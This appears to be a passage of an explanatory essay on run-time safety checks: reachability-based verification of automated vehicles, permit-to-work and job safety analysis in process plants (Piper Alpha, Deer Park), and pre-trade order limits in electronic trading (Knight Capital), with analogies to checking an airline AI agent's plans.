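In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan tested online verification on a Cadillac in 2014. The car swerved round an obstacle and back into its lane 27 times at a former steelworks in Pittsburgh. For safety, the obstacle and the oncoming vehicles existed only in the software. Checking the manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds and driving it took 7.5, so the check could finish before the manoeuvre did, which was fast enough for planned driving. If a child steps into the street, the check has to finish in about 0.1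 seconds, which Althoff and Dolan said was not yet possible. They proposed verifying a few typical emergency manoeuvres in advance and storing the results.

Reachable sets grow quickly. If another vehicle can accelerate at up to a metres per second squared in any direction, then after t seconds it may be anywhere within ½at² of the place it would have reached at constant velocity. With a = 7, the value Althoff and Dolan chose, the radius is 3.5 metres after one second, 14 after two and more than 31 after three. Traffic rules shrink the area, since the program assumes that other drivers stay in their lanes and don't greatly exceed the speed limit. Once it detects a driver breaking one of these rules, it stops assuming that the driver will obey that rule. Even so, almost any plan that lasts several seconds in traffic will cross an area where somebody might be, so a verifier that required the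 whole plan to be safe would reject nearly every plan.

Pek and Althoff avoid this by approving only the first part of the plan, together with a way out. Their program works through these steps in each planning cycle:

1. It takes the trajectory that the car's ordinary planner proposes.
2. It computes every legal movement that the other road users could make.
3. It finds the last moment on the trajectory from which the car could still brake or swerve to safety whatever they do.
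4. From that moment it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre that leaves the car in a state it can hold safely for as long as necessary, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If it succeeds, the car may follow the new trajectory as far as that moment. If it fails, the car keeps to the last approved trajectory, including the fail-safe manoeuvre at its end.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle it either receives a new trajectory with a verified safe fallback or continues with the old one, which already has a fallback. It therefore always has a safe option, provided the assumptions hold. This is true however bad the ordinary planner is. In one test, Pek and Althoff replaced that planner with a program that chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side, and the car still stopped in front of a foam dummy vehicle.

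An airline agent could follow a similar rule and start a step only after checking that it has a way to leave the passenger no worse off. When moving her to tonight's flight, it would secure the new seat before cancelling the old one, so that she keeps her original booking if the change fails. This rule is easier for cars to follow because they can usually stop safely in a suitable place, while the agent has no comparable fallback once a refund has gone to a stranger's card.

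The test car, a BMW, remained safe in all 127 drives, in which the other road users were foam dummies and simulated vehicles. The check took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three scenarios that Pek and Althoff describe in detail, and an average of about 36 milliseconds in dense recorded traffic. These times are well below the 100 milliseconds that could not be achieved in 2014.

The recorded traffic is also the best evidence on false alarms. A person drove the BMW four times along a 17-kilometre commuter route near Munich in March 2019. Afterwards, the program checked the driver's actions as if they were a planner's. In the drive with the most interventions, it made 6,157 checks and approved 6,056. Pek and Althoff reviewed the other 101 by hand and judged 47 justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The remaining 54 were false alarms.

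| Reason for a false alarm | Number |
|---|---|
| The program's map had no right-of-way rules, so it expected vehicles to move when they would have waited | 33 |
| The calculation failed for numerical reasons | 14 |
| A vehicle ahead drove off the edge of the map into a car park, so the program assumed it might go anywhere | 7 |

If the 6,056 approved moments were all safe, the false alarm rate was 0.9%. At that rate, the airline would stop about 90 sound plans a day. The consequences for the car were mild, since consecutive alarms often belonged to one incident. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

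Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call their guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. A driver who runs a red light can still hit it. The standard makes sense for assigning blame, and a car that had to guard against every possible violation could hardly move. But a passenger may care more about whether there is a crash than whose fault it was.

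### Faster checks in 2026, and planners that are hard to check

Pek and Althoff's program verifies one escape manoeuvre in each cycle. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, compute reachable sets for 1,024 candidate manoeuvres nearly 60 times a second. To reduce the computation, they record only a lower and an upper limit for each variable, such as position or speed. Finding a reachable set this way takes about twice as much computation as simulating the manoeuvre once, and a graphics processor handles all the candidates at the same time. The controller discards candidates whose reachable sets leave the track and picks the best remaining one.

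Gould and colleagues ran this controller 540 times in a racing simulation with random disturbances. It crashed 26 times, compared with 141 crashes in 540 runs of a controller that ignored the disturbances when it checked for safety. In 25 of the 26 crashes, the car had started so close to the edge that probably nothing could have saved it. The safer controller also finished 504 races, compared with 44 for the other, which usually stalled when it didn't crash. The results therefore don't show that safety checks reduce performance, though a comparison with a better controller might have. Another method, which used a precomputed table, needed 115 hours of preparation for the same car model and still crashed within three laps because its grid was too coarse.

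The guarantee covers only the next 0.6 seconds. The controller doesn't require a safe way out to exist at the end of that time, as Pek and Althoff's does, and Gould and colleagues suspect this caused the one remaining crash. In a hardware test, they drove a palm-sized car for more than 35 laps without a collision. Cameras in the room gave it very precise position data, which cars on public roads can't rely on having.

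Plans from large generative AI models present a different difficulty, because these models have millions of parameters or more, while the tools that can prove facts about neural networks only work on networks with up to a few hundred neurons. Nath and colleagues study planners built on such models, including one in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draws a route for a small wheeled robot from a photograph of a room and an instruction. They analyze one route at a time rather than the model that produced it. They train a very small network to keep the robot on the route, then compute the robot's reachable set under that network's control.

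This works, but one calculation took between 52 seconds for a simple wheeled robot and 36 minutes for a drone whose whole plan lasted five seconds. So the researchers verify routes beforehand and build a library of approved ones. During operation, the generative model proposes a route and the robot follows the most similar one in the library. When the robot followed Gemini's own routes, with the small network steering, only 16% of 50 trials were safe. The library routes were proven safe from the same starting area.

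The library is a set of plan templates, and verifying it is design-time analysis. Heß, Althoff and Sattel had done the same with conventional planners, analysing short pieces of motion in advance because verification during operation was often too slow. Another way to save time is to accept a rougher answer. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a quick, very cautious check and refine it for as long as computing time remains. The car therefore always has an answer, though in a crowded junction it may have to act on the cautious one.

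### Hazards that the run-time model leaves out

A team must carry out a hazard analysis, listing the threats, the barriers and the ways the system can fail, before it can draw a bow-tie for ReSonAte. Haupt's framework for a motorway driving function starts from an extended version of the ISO 26262 analysis and turns the results into rules that the car applies as it drives. If the team never thought of a flooded underpass, the bow-tie won't include it, and the car can drive into the water while its estimated risk of collision stays low.

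A program that uses reachable sets is too cautious if it leaves out a rule, because it allows for movements that nobody will make. In Munich, missing right-of-way rules caused 33 false alarms this way. The program underestimates the risk if it leaves out a danger. For example, a mattress that slides off a lorry's roof is in no reachable set unless the program treats loose cargo as something that can move into the road. People quickly notice false alarms because they are annoying, but an omitted danger may go unnoticed until the first accident.

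Run-time assessment can handle new combinations of known dangers. Engineers don't have to foresee a cyclist, a bus and a wet tram track at a particular junction, as long as the model includes cyclists, buses and tyre grip. A large share of the unforeseen situations on open roads are probably of this kind, so this is a substantial advantage.

Errors in perception are harder to contain. Althoff and Dolan assume that the sensors detect every relevant road user, so their proof doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the camera missed. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, relax this assumption for places the car can't see. Wherever a lane disappears behind a parked lorry or runs beyond the sensors' range, they assume that a vehicle is just out of sight, moving at any speed up to a realistic limit, and compute where it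 could go. The car then approaches a blind junction slowly enough to stop. This method handles hidden road users, at least in simulation, but not those in plain view whom the software fails to recognise. It also needs a correct map and an accurate position.

A car can also estimate at each moment how likely its perception software is to be wrong, and keep larger margins when that estimate is high. Schneider and colleagues report that these estimates are often so high that the car would react too often, and that combining them over several moments can help. In the Munich traffic, 18 of the 47 justified interventions came from uncertainty about the surroundings rather than driver error.

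Most of the published evidence comes from simulation or from small test vehicles. Hartsell and colleagues tested only in simulators, as did Haupt. The BMW drives involved a full-sized car, but the people and vehicles it avoided were made of foam or simulated. The Munich study used real traffic, but the program only assessed a human driver's choices afterwards. A replay can't show how drivers behind would have reacted if the car had braked for a false alarm. None of these studies compares accident rates on public roads with and without run-time assessment, which would be the most persuasive evidence for the method.

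### What regulators and standards accept

Functional safety standards were designed for machines with little automation and few connections to other machines. Schneider and colleagues judged in 2024 that these standards give too little guidance for automated systems that cooperate. They also saw that safety engineers were increasingly accepting run-time methods and that standards groups were discussing them. In Europe, the AI Act and the newer machinery rules set broad safety requirements, and technical standards have to supply the detail. The standards for the AI Act were still in preparation when Schneider and colleagues wrote.

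UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets the conditions for approving systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. A manufacturer has to show the approval authority a hazard analysis of the design, and the regulation names STPA among the suitable methods. It also sets minimum following distances for speeds up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the gap must be at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres. Within those limits, the system must adapt its speed to the road and the weather. A manufacturer could therefore use dynamic risk assessment to lengthen the gap in heavy rain, but not to justify a 13-metre gap at 60 km/h on a dry road, which is the kind of gain that critics of worst-case assumptions hope for.

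Regulators face difficulty partly because the more capable risk models may themselves use machine learning. Safety standards for ordinary software prescribe development measures known to keep dangerous faults rare, but Schneider and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can find equally effective measures for AI-based risk models. For now, they propose protection in layers. An intelligent outer layer adjusts the car's behaviour to the situation and should prevent nearly all problems. Behind it, a simple safety function, developed and checked by conventional methods, has to keep the car safe if the outer layer misjudges the risk.

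## The case for doing both in process plants

Chemical plants and oil platforms also protect people in layers, but humans do the analysis at every stage. Engineers study the design of the plant in a HAZOP. Later, before workers weld near a tank or open a pipe, those who will do the job go through it step by step in a job safety analysis (JSA), which construction firms usually call a job hazard analysis. An authorised person then issues a written permit to work, which allows one hazardous job at a stated place and time, under stated precautions.

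The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its main advice on permits in *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (HSG250, 2005). In *Why are permit to work systems important?*, HSE explains that ordinary instructions are adequate for most work and that permits are for riskier jobs, such as welding, entering a vessel or cutting into a pipe that carries a hazardous substance. HSE also warns that a permit doesn't make a job safe by itself and can't replace a thorough risk assessment, but can only help people apply that assessment to the job.

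### Opening one flange

A flange is a bolted joint between two lengths of pipe. Maintenance crews often open flanges, for example to replace a worn gasket. Any liquid or gas still under pressure in the pipe then comes out at the crew. Suppose a crew has to replace a gasket on a pipe that carries hot solvent from a pump to a tank.

Years earlier, a team spent several weeks on the HAZOP of the design. For this pipe, they applied the guide word "reverse" and asked what would happen if solvent ran back from the tank while the pump was off. They recommended a valve that could be locked shut on each side of the flange, with a drain between the two valves. Today's crew sees that work as symbols on a drawing and a few lines in the maintenance procedure. The team could not know what day somebody would open the flange or what else would be happening around it.

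The crew and its foreman do the JSA shortly before the job, in perhaps half an hour. They list the steps: find the flange, confirm that the pipe is empty, loosen the bolts, part the joint, change the gasket and retighten everything. For each step they write down what could go wrong and what they will do about it. In *Job Safety Analysis PTW*, Bodiagina, who trains workers in safety, recalls a tank that seemed empty because of a faulty sensor, until a worker opened it and hot liquid poured out. A crew that has thought of this loosens the bolts gradually, so that any liquid seeps out slowly and they have time to react. Bodiagina says a permit wouldn't normally go into that much detail.

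The permit comes last. An operator responsible for that part of the plant walks to the flange with the crew and checks that the two valves are locked shut and the drain is open. The operator also finds out who else is working nearby, since a welder on the next platform could ignite solvent vapour. The operator writes down when the permit expires, and the crew leader signs to accept the conditions. When the job is over, the crew hands the permit back to confirm that the pipe is whole again and the pump can restart.

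| | HAZOP | Job safety analysis | Permit to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A leader and specialists from several disciplines | The crew and its foreman | An operator, with the crew leader |
| Time needed | Weeks | Perhaps half an hour | Up to an hour or so, plus any wait for the operator |
| Result for the next stage | Valves and drains on the drawings, and a maintenance procedure | A list of steps, hazards and precautions to attach to the permit | A signed record that goes back to the operator after the job |
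| New information | How the process could send material to the flange | How this crew will do the work, and with what tools | Today's valve positions, neighbouring jobs and the end of the shift |

Checking a job against other work in progress would also help the airline agent. Suppose a passenger asks it to cancel a booking for two people while her husband, in another conversation, asks it to move the same booking to a later flight. Even if each plan passed every rule check, the couple could end up with no seats. The airline can prevent this by letting only one plan at a time change a booking, much as a fitter padlocks a valve. Software can apply such a lock automatically, 10,000 times a day.

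### Two jobs on one pump at Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, had a permit system when it exploded on 6 July 1988. Two pumps, A and B, sent condensate (a liquid made up mainly of propane) into the oil export line. The day shift had taken pump A out of service for maintenance while pump B kept running. As a separate job, workers removed pump A's pressure relief valve for testing. According to *Process Safety*, by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, they had not finished when the day shift ended at 6 pm, so they left the valve off until the next day. A loosely connected metal plate covered the open pipe. Nobody told the night shift that the valve was missing.

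That evening pump B failed and would not restart, and rising liquid levels threatened to shut down the whole platform. The night shift knew that pump A was out of service but, according to IChemE's *Piper Alpha incident summary*, believed that maintenance had not yet begun. They restored power to pump A and started it. The plate was not readily visible from the pump, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history*. Condensate leaked past the plate and caught fire, and 167 people died.

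Lord Cullen's public inquiry could identify only the most likely cause because little physical evidence survived. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports the inquiry's estimate that as little as 30 kg of condensate, escaping over 30 seconds, produced the first explosion.

Removing a relief valve for testing and restarting a pump whose maintenance has not begun are both ordinary jobs. The hazard came from the combination, and a reviewer who looked at only one of the jobs could reasonably have approved it. Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) describes the defects in the platform's permit system as severe and numerous. According to Oil & Gas Journal (1990), the Cullen report also found that the operator, Occidental, had not trained people well enough to make the system effective.

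Much of HSE's present advice would have helped that night. HSE tells companies to link related permits and to display current ones where staff can see which equipment is out of use. If a job runs past the end of a shift, the crew should leave it in a safe state with clear instructions for the next crew. Bodiagina adds that each worker should put a personal lock on the valve or lockbox, even if someone else's lock is already there. If the people who removed the relief valve had left their own lock on pump A's power supply overnight, the night shift would probably have had to find out why before starting the pump.

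### What permits looked like in ordinary plants

*A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms* (Riley and Weyman, 1995) cites figures HSE published in 1987, in which 30% of recorded incidents in the British chemical industry involved maintenance. Inadequate or missing permit systems played a part in 20% of those, or about 6% of all recorded incidents. A notice about an HSE leaflet, *Permit-to-work systems* (1998), puts maintenance's share at a third of all accidents and lists the lack of adequate permit systems as the largest single cause.

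These figures are old. They also combine cases where a company had no permit system, which are a reason to introduce permits, with cases where a company ran one badly, which are a reason not to rely on them. They don't show how many permitted jobs went well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

Riley and Weyman, who were HSE researchers, looked more closely at 19 companies with fewer than 250 workers each. They collected the companies' permit forms and interviewed 50 fitters, supervisors and managers. Almost every form had a space for precautions, but only 20% had one for identifying hazards. Permit issuers usually identified the hazards in their heads, and the precautions were sometimes worse as a result. Some issuers wrote "gloves and goggles" on every permit. Others gave the location as "east side of building B", or described the job as "maintenance work".

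The survey appeared seven years after Piper Alpha, yet 70% of responses indicated that the company's permit did not deal with interactions between jobs. Fitters and their managers also understood permits differently. Thirty-five percent of fitters said they would probably carry on and do what was needed if the work differed from the description on the permit, but few supervisors or managers expected them to.

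Delay was by far the most common complaint, and it arose mainly because the people who could issue permits were hard to find. Yet most of the companies issued fewer than four permits a day, and only the petrochemical sites issued more than twenty. Five companies required a permit for every job, including changing a light bulb. Riley and Weyman thought this discredited the system, because workers came to see permits as an obstruction.

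### The wrong flange at Deer Park

On 10 October 2024, contractors at the PEMEX Deer Park refinery in Texas opened the wrong flange and released about 12 tonnes of hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill almost instantly at high concentrations. Two workers died. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, published its investigation as *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026).

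The refinery had two identical units side by side for separating hydrogen sulfide from a liquid. One was running and the other was shut down for maintenance. A crew had to remove 15 blinds, which are metal plates that block pipes, from the shut-down unit. Thirteen were on pipes where the crew would not be exposed to hydrogen sulfide. The last two were on pipes that could let the gas leak back, so the crew needed masks with their own air supply to remove those. The refinery's rules allowed one permit to cover several jobs only if the hazards and safeguards were the same, but at 8:18 am an operator issued a single permit for all 15 blinds. It carried the note "Ops present for each break", meaning an operator should be there whenever the crew opened a pipe.

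The operator walked round the unit with the crew and confirmed that the pipes at the first 13 blinds had no pressure. He left the last two for later because he expected to be there when the crew reached them. After watching the crew deal with 12 blinds, he left for other duties. The foreman told investigators that he thought the note applied only to the first opening of the day and that he had verbal permission to continue. At about 3:30 pm the operator briefed his replacement and went home.

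The crew then reached one of the last two blinds, number 407. It was on one of two identical, unlabelled pipes a metre and a half apart, and the other pipe belonged to the running unit. Operators had hung the tag for blind 407 on a railing above, and the crew did not see it. The crew had spent the previous days in the neighbouring sulfur unit, where every pipe was shut off and empty and workers marked blinds with red locking devices, so they were looking mainly for those devices. Nobody had told them that the new job was next to live equipment. They saw a locking device on the running pipe and began to unbolt the flange there. At 4:23 pm, eight hours after the operator issued the permit, the flange burst open. The gas killed one of the two men at the flange and another contractor about 75 metres downwind in the sulfur unit.

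The refinery's written procedure for this maintenance already warned that hydrogen sulfide from a large leak could drift into neighbouring units. The permit rules required the issuer to assess conflicts with neighbouring units on a separate form, which could have revealed that dozens of contractors were working downwind that day. Somebody ticked the box on the permit to confirm the review, but nobody filled in the form. An operator told investigators, "That box probably gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it". CSB also found that the form gave no guidance on how to do the assessment, so even a careful issuer would have had to invent a method.

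CSB describes two similar accidents from 2025. At a PBF Energy refinery in California, contractors who did not know what the site's tags meant opened the wrong flange and started a fire that lasted three days. At an Olin chemical plant in Texas, the permit correctly named the part that needed replacing, but the operators had emptied the pipes around an identical part instead. The contractors followed the permit and released more than three tonnes of chlorine.

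Studying the Olin permit could not have exposed the mistake, because the error was in the plant. The airline has the same problem if an evaluator approves a plan to cancel one Mr Smith's booking and the agent then opens the record of another Mr Smith on the same flight. The airline needs to check at cancellation as well as at approval, for instance by comparing the booking reference in the plan with the one on the open record.

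### Why job analyses turn into paperwork

Construction crews also use job safety analyses (JSAs) and often complete them without much thought. Memarian, Brooks and Le (2022), in *Obstacles and Solutions to Implementing Job Hazard Analysis in Construction*, examined 30 JSAs and interviewed 23 people at 17 American companies. A JSA is supposed to make the crew think about the job, but managers had filled in 25 of the 30 beforehand. Three were checklists, and only two were blank forms for the crew to complete at the worksite.

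Every document listed activities, hazards and controls, but the level of detail varied widely. Some specified the exact gloves and protective suit for electrical work, while others included only the instruction to "wear proper PPE" (personal protective equipment). Only 7% had photographs or other illustrations, although interviewees named poor reading skills and language barriers as major problems.

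The interviewees said that crews often "pencil whipped" the forms, completing them without taking in the content. They blamed tight schedules, long and wordy documents, and workers' belief that the finished form would go unused. The managers who wrote the documents often weren't regularly on site, so the hazards on paper might not match current conditions, which would give workers good reason to stop reading. The managers also tended to start from regulations rather than from the task.

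This was a small study of construction companies, which differ from process plants, and Memarian and colleagues found the interviewees through their own industry partners. Pandemic restrictions kept them from interviewing frontline workers, so managers and safety staff gave almost all the explanations of why workers don't take the forms seriously. The interviewees' criticism of prefilled forms is more convincing, because managers write most of those forms.

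The same thing could happen with an automatic evaluator of plans. If the airline had an AI model write a hazard analysis for each of its 10,000 daily plans, the model could produce fluent lists of risks that were largely the same from one booking to the next. Staff would soon stop reading them. To check whether the analysis was still useful, the airline could count how often it led to a change in a plan, or insert some plans with known faults and see how many the evaluator caught.

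### What defenders reply, and the remedies they have tried

People who defend the combination accept most of these criticisms but blame the way companies carry it out. Bodiagina argues that a plant needs both the JSA and the permit because they serve different people. Managers use the permit to make sure technicians have drained the tank and the laboratory has tested the air. Workers use the JSA to connect rules they already know to the specific risks of the job. She also thinks workers are more likely to follow precautions they helped write.

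She also describes a case in which the permit and the JSA conflicted. A client's permit required a contractor's crew to wear chemical suits, but the crew decided in their JSA that they needed the suits only for the most dangerous part of the job, and took them off afterwards. A safety officer found them in breach of the permit and stopped the work. Bodiagina thinks the crew's analysis was sensible, but that they should have asked the issuer to change the permit. She recommends preparing the two documents together, with the JSA attached to the permit. An evaluator of AI plans needs a similar restriction. If it concludes that one of the airline's refund limits is too strict for a particular passenger, somebody with authority over the limit should decide whether to relax it.

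CSB's findings on Deer Park also support the method in principle. If the operator had written a separate permit for the two gas pipes just before the crew opened them, he would have had to inspect the site again and would probably have been there to point out the right flange. In CSB's view, that would have prevented the accident.

This defence can excuse too much, since almost any failure can be seen as a departure from procedure. At Deer Park, the operators had other work, and several already thought borrowing a crew from the shut-down unit was unwise. The refinery had a system for auditing permits but did not follow it. A safeguard that depends on busy people paying close attention to a familiar form will sometimes fail, and a company should plan for that. Kletz had warned that describing the equipment to a worker, or even showing it to him, was not enough to prevent this kind of mistake.

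The more promising remedies therefore place the check at the equipment. Since the accident, the refinery has required operators to hang the tag on the blind. The worker who will open the joint has to sign the tag, and so does anyone who replaces that worker. The refinery already had a similar rule for cutting pipes, which used signed orange tape to show exactly where to cut, but had never extended it to flanges.

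Hospitals have a similar problem with operations on the wrong part of the body. In a study cited by CSB, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, looked at organisations that adopted its tools for preventing these errors, including having the surgeon mark the site. Cases with an identifiable risk of a wrong-site operation fell by 46% at the scheduling stage, 63% in the area where patients wait for surgery and 51% in the operating room. The Joint Commission counted risks rather than wrong-site operations themselves, which are too rare to measure easily in a small group of hospitals.

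Riley and Weyman recommend forms that combine a list of prompts with space to write. The prompts remind people of hazards they might forget, and writing makes them think in a way that ticking boxes doesn't. Some of the construction companies gave workers one-page cards with four or five steps for each dangerous condition. One company replaced the form with a daily meeting around a whiteboard at the place of work, and crew members took turns leading it. Memarian and colleagues did not measure whether any of these changes reduced injuries.

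Electronic permits could solve some of the problems with paper. Part of the trouble on Piper Alpha was that information about pump A was kept in more than one place, and a program can easily show every open job on a piece of equipment before anyone restarts it. It can also refuse to issue a permit while a required form is blank, though people may then fill the form with meaningless text. If the program also received live readings from the plant, it could withdraw a permit when somebody opened a valve that was supposed to stay shut. It would still depend on the sensors, and a faulty one misled the worker at Bodiagina's tank. Even correct valve readings would not have revealed the mistake at Deer Park, where the maintenance unit was isolated but the crew was undoing bolts on the other one. HSE advises companies considering electronic permits to assess the risks of the changeover and to train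 people in the permit process as well as the software.

Companies can also issue fewer permits. Riley and Weyman advise keeping them for jobs that need them and controlling routine work with standard procedures, which saves time and helps people take the remaining permits seriously. A busy petrochemical site in their survey might issue 20 permits a day. If the airline gave that many plans a full individual review each day, it would review one in 500 and run the other 9,980 on approved templates and rule checks. The weak point is deciding which work is routine. Riley and Weyman thought the main danger was a job that looked routine but differed in some small but important way, because a fitter would assume the usual procedure applied and get on with it.

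## The case for fixed limits checked on every order in electronic trading

Stockbrokers' computers check every order, so brokers don't have to decide which ones are routine enough to skip. A single trading program can send more than 1,000 orders a second. At that rate, the airline agent's 10,000 daily plans would take less than ten seconds. Nobody could read orders that fast, so the broker's software compares each one with fixed limits and blocks any that exceed them. Regulators in the United States and Europe require these very simple rule checks.

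The main argument for checking every order against fixed limits is that a faulty program can do great damage before anyone notices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, gave a hypothetical example in its explanation of Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. It described a malfunctioning program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program has already sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million (SEC, 2010).

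### What the American and European rules require

Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks at all, which traders called "naked" access. The rule ended that practice. Before an order leaves, the broker's system must now block it if:

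- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
- its price or size suggests a mistake, or it looks like a duplicate;
- it breaks a trading rule that applies before entry, such as a halt in trading;
- the broker or customer isn't allowed to trade that security.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, has applied since January 2018. It requires limits on each order's price, value and number of shares, and on how many messages a firm may send to place, change or cancel orders. If a trading strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must shut down until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must also have "kill functionality" that immediately cancels any or all of their unexecuted orders.

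Both sets of rules prevent customers from controlling the limits on their own orders. An American broker can't rely on a hedge fund's own risk software, however good, because the SEC thought the fund would then be policing itself. The broker can buy software from an independent supplier as long as only the broker can adjust the limits. European firms that give clients electronic access must likewise keep sole control of the settings. A European firm may send an order that its own controls have blocked only in exceptional cases and for one specific trade. Its risk managers must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. *Pre trade controls*, published by the Vienna stock exchange (Wiener Börse), explains that European trading venues must also check every order before it enters the order book.

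American brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. European firms must assess their algorithms and controls every year and test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Someone appointed by senior management must also review any material change before the firm makes it.

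### One order and five checks

Suppose a fund sends its broker an order to buy 5,000 shares at up to $20.10 each, when the market price is $20.00. With invented but plausible limits, the checks might go like this:

| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | 10,000 shares and $250,000 | 5,000 shares, worth $100,500 | Pass |
| Price band | Within 5% of the market price, so at most $21.00 | $20.10 | Pass |
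| Duplicate test | No identical order in the past half-second | Last identical order 40 seconds ago | Pass |
| Message rate | 100 messages a second | 41st message this second | Pass |
| Cumulative credit | $1,000,000 | $930,000 from earlier orders, so $1,030,500 in total | Block |

The size and price checks use only the order itself and the market price. The duplicate test and the message count also look at earlier messages, but only over a very short period, and neither adds up any money. Only the credit check looks across all the fund's orders to see how much they could cost together:

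exposure from earlier orders + value of the new order ≤ credit limit

This has the same form as the condition an STPA team would write for the airline's refunds. The order itself is ordinary, and the broker would have accepted it if the fund had traded less that day.

The other checks are still useful because they catch different mistakes. In one of the SEC's examples, a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 accidentally orders 2 shares at $2,000. The order is worth $4,000 either way, so a limit on value wouldn't catch the mistake, but a price band would.

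The duplicate test is harder to set because a customer may intend to place the same order twice. Brokers raised this problem before the SEC adopted the rule. The SEC kept the requirement but let brokers take each customer's trading patterns into account.

The credit check counts orders as soon as the fund sends them. The SEC considered it too risky to wait for completed trades, because a fast program can build up a large exposure in the meantime. However, some strategies complete only a small share of their orders, so brokers may discount the value of those orders using a reasonable model. If one order in ten normally leads to a trade, $5 million of orders might count as $500,000. The discount assumes that the program is behaving normally, which is doubtful in the cases where the limit matters most. The SEC tells brokers to keep monitoring the accuracy of these models.

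A broker can also check credit separately at each exchange, but then it has to divide up the limit. With five exchanges and a $1 million limit, the fund gets $200,000 at each, and can't use credit left over at one exchange to trade at another. A shared running total would let the fund trade more under the same overall limit.

### How a check can take less than a microsecond

Many trading firms compete to be first, so they dislike any delay. One told the SEC that requiring independent risk software "could destroy the business model" of some arrangements because it might add delay.

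Brokers can shorten the delay with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. On an ordinary computer, an order may pass from the network card through the operating system to a processor, which works through a program's instructions and sometimes has to wait for memory or other tasks. On an FPGA, each limit can have its own circuit. The circuits read the order's price and quantity as the message arrives, and all make their comparisons at the same time. The chip keeps the running totals in its own memory. If it runs at 300 million cycles a second and the checks need 30 cycles, they take 100 nanoseconds.

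Vendors advertise delays below a microsecond, and some claim far less. These figures are the vendors' own and depend on what each vendor measures, such as whether it includes the time needed to receive the message and send it on.

The microsecond step can be this fast because it includes no hazard analysis. The chip only adds numbers and compares them with limits that people set beforehand. Someone had to decide that the broker could safely give this fund $1 million of credit, and that a price more than 5% from the market was probably a mistake. The SEC expects brokers to base credit limits on a study of the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to document their decisions.

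This takes far longer than the check. The SEC estimated that the average broker would need 150 hours to set up the required technology in-house and 115 hours a year to maintain it. Those averages are low partly because most brokers already had many of the controls. Two commenters expected outside systems to cost over $1 million and over $2 million a year. A faster chip could speed up the check, but it wouldn't improve any of the limits.

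### Knight Capital: millions of small orders

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the problem back to "Power Peg", an old function in Knight's program for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order had been filled, without testing whether the function still worked.

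In July 2012 Knight began installing a replacement for Power Peg that reused its activation setting. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made them run Power Peg too.

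The trades totaled more than 397 million shares but averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would have done little. Knight had a price limit of 9.5%, but it didn't apply to these orders because customers had sent them before the market opened. The firm most needed a limit on the total. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could block orders.

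By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in another 74. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second. An automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the orders within the first second, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped them in about 40 seconds. Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

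Knight also missed a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Knight had reviewed its controls to comply with Rule 15c3-5, but the initial review mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Neither that review nor the later ones considered what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. A HAZOP team would have had a good chance of asking that question, because "more" is a standard HAZOP guide word and "more orders leaving than customers requested" is an obvious deviation. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without looking more broadly at how it prevented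 mistaken orders.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight lacked the automatic overall limit that the rule required, so the case is weak evidence against fixed limits. The case also gives a reason not to rely on an annual review to find missing controls, especially if the reviewers start from a list of the controls they already have.

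### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one window

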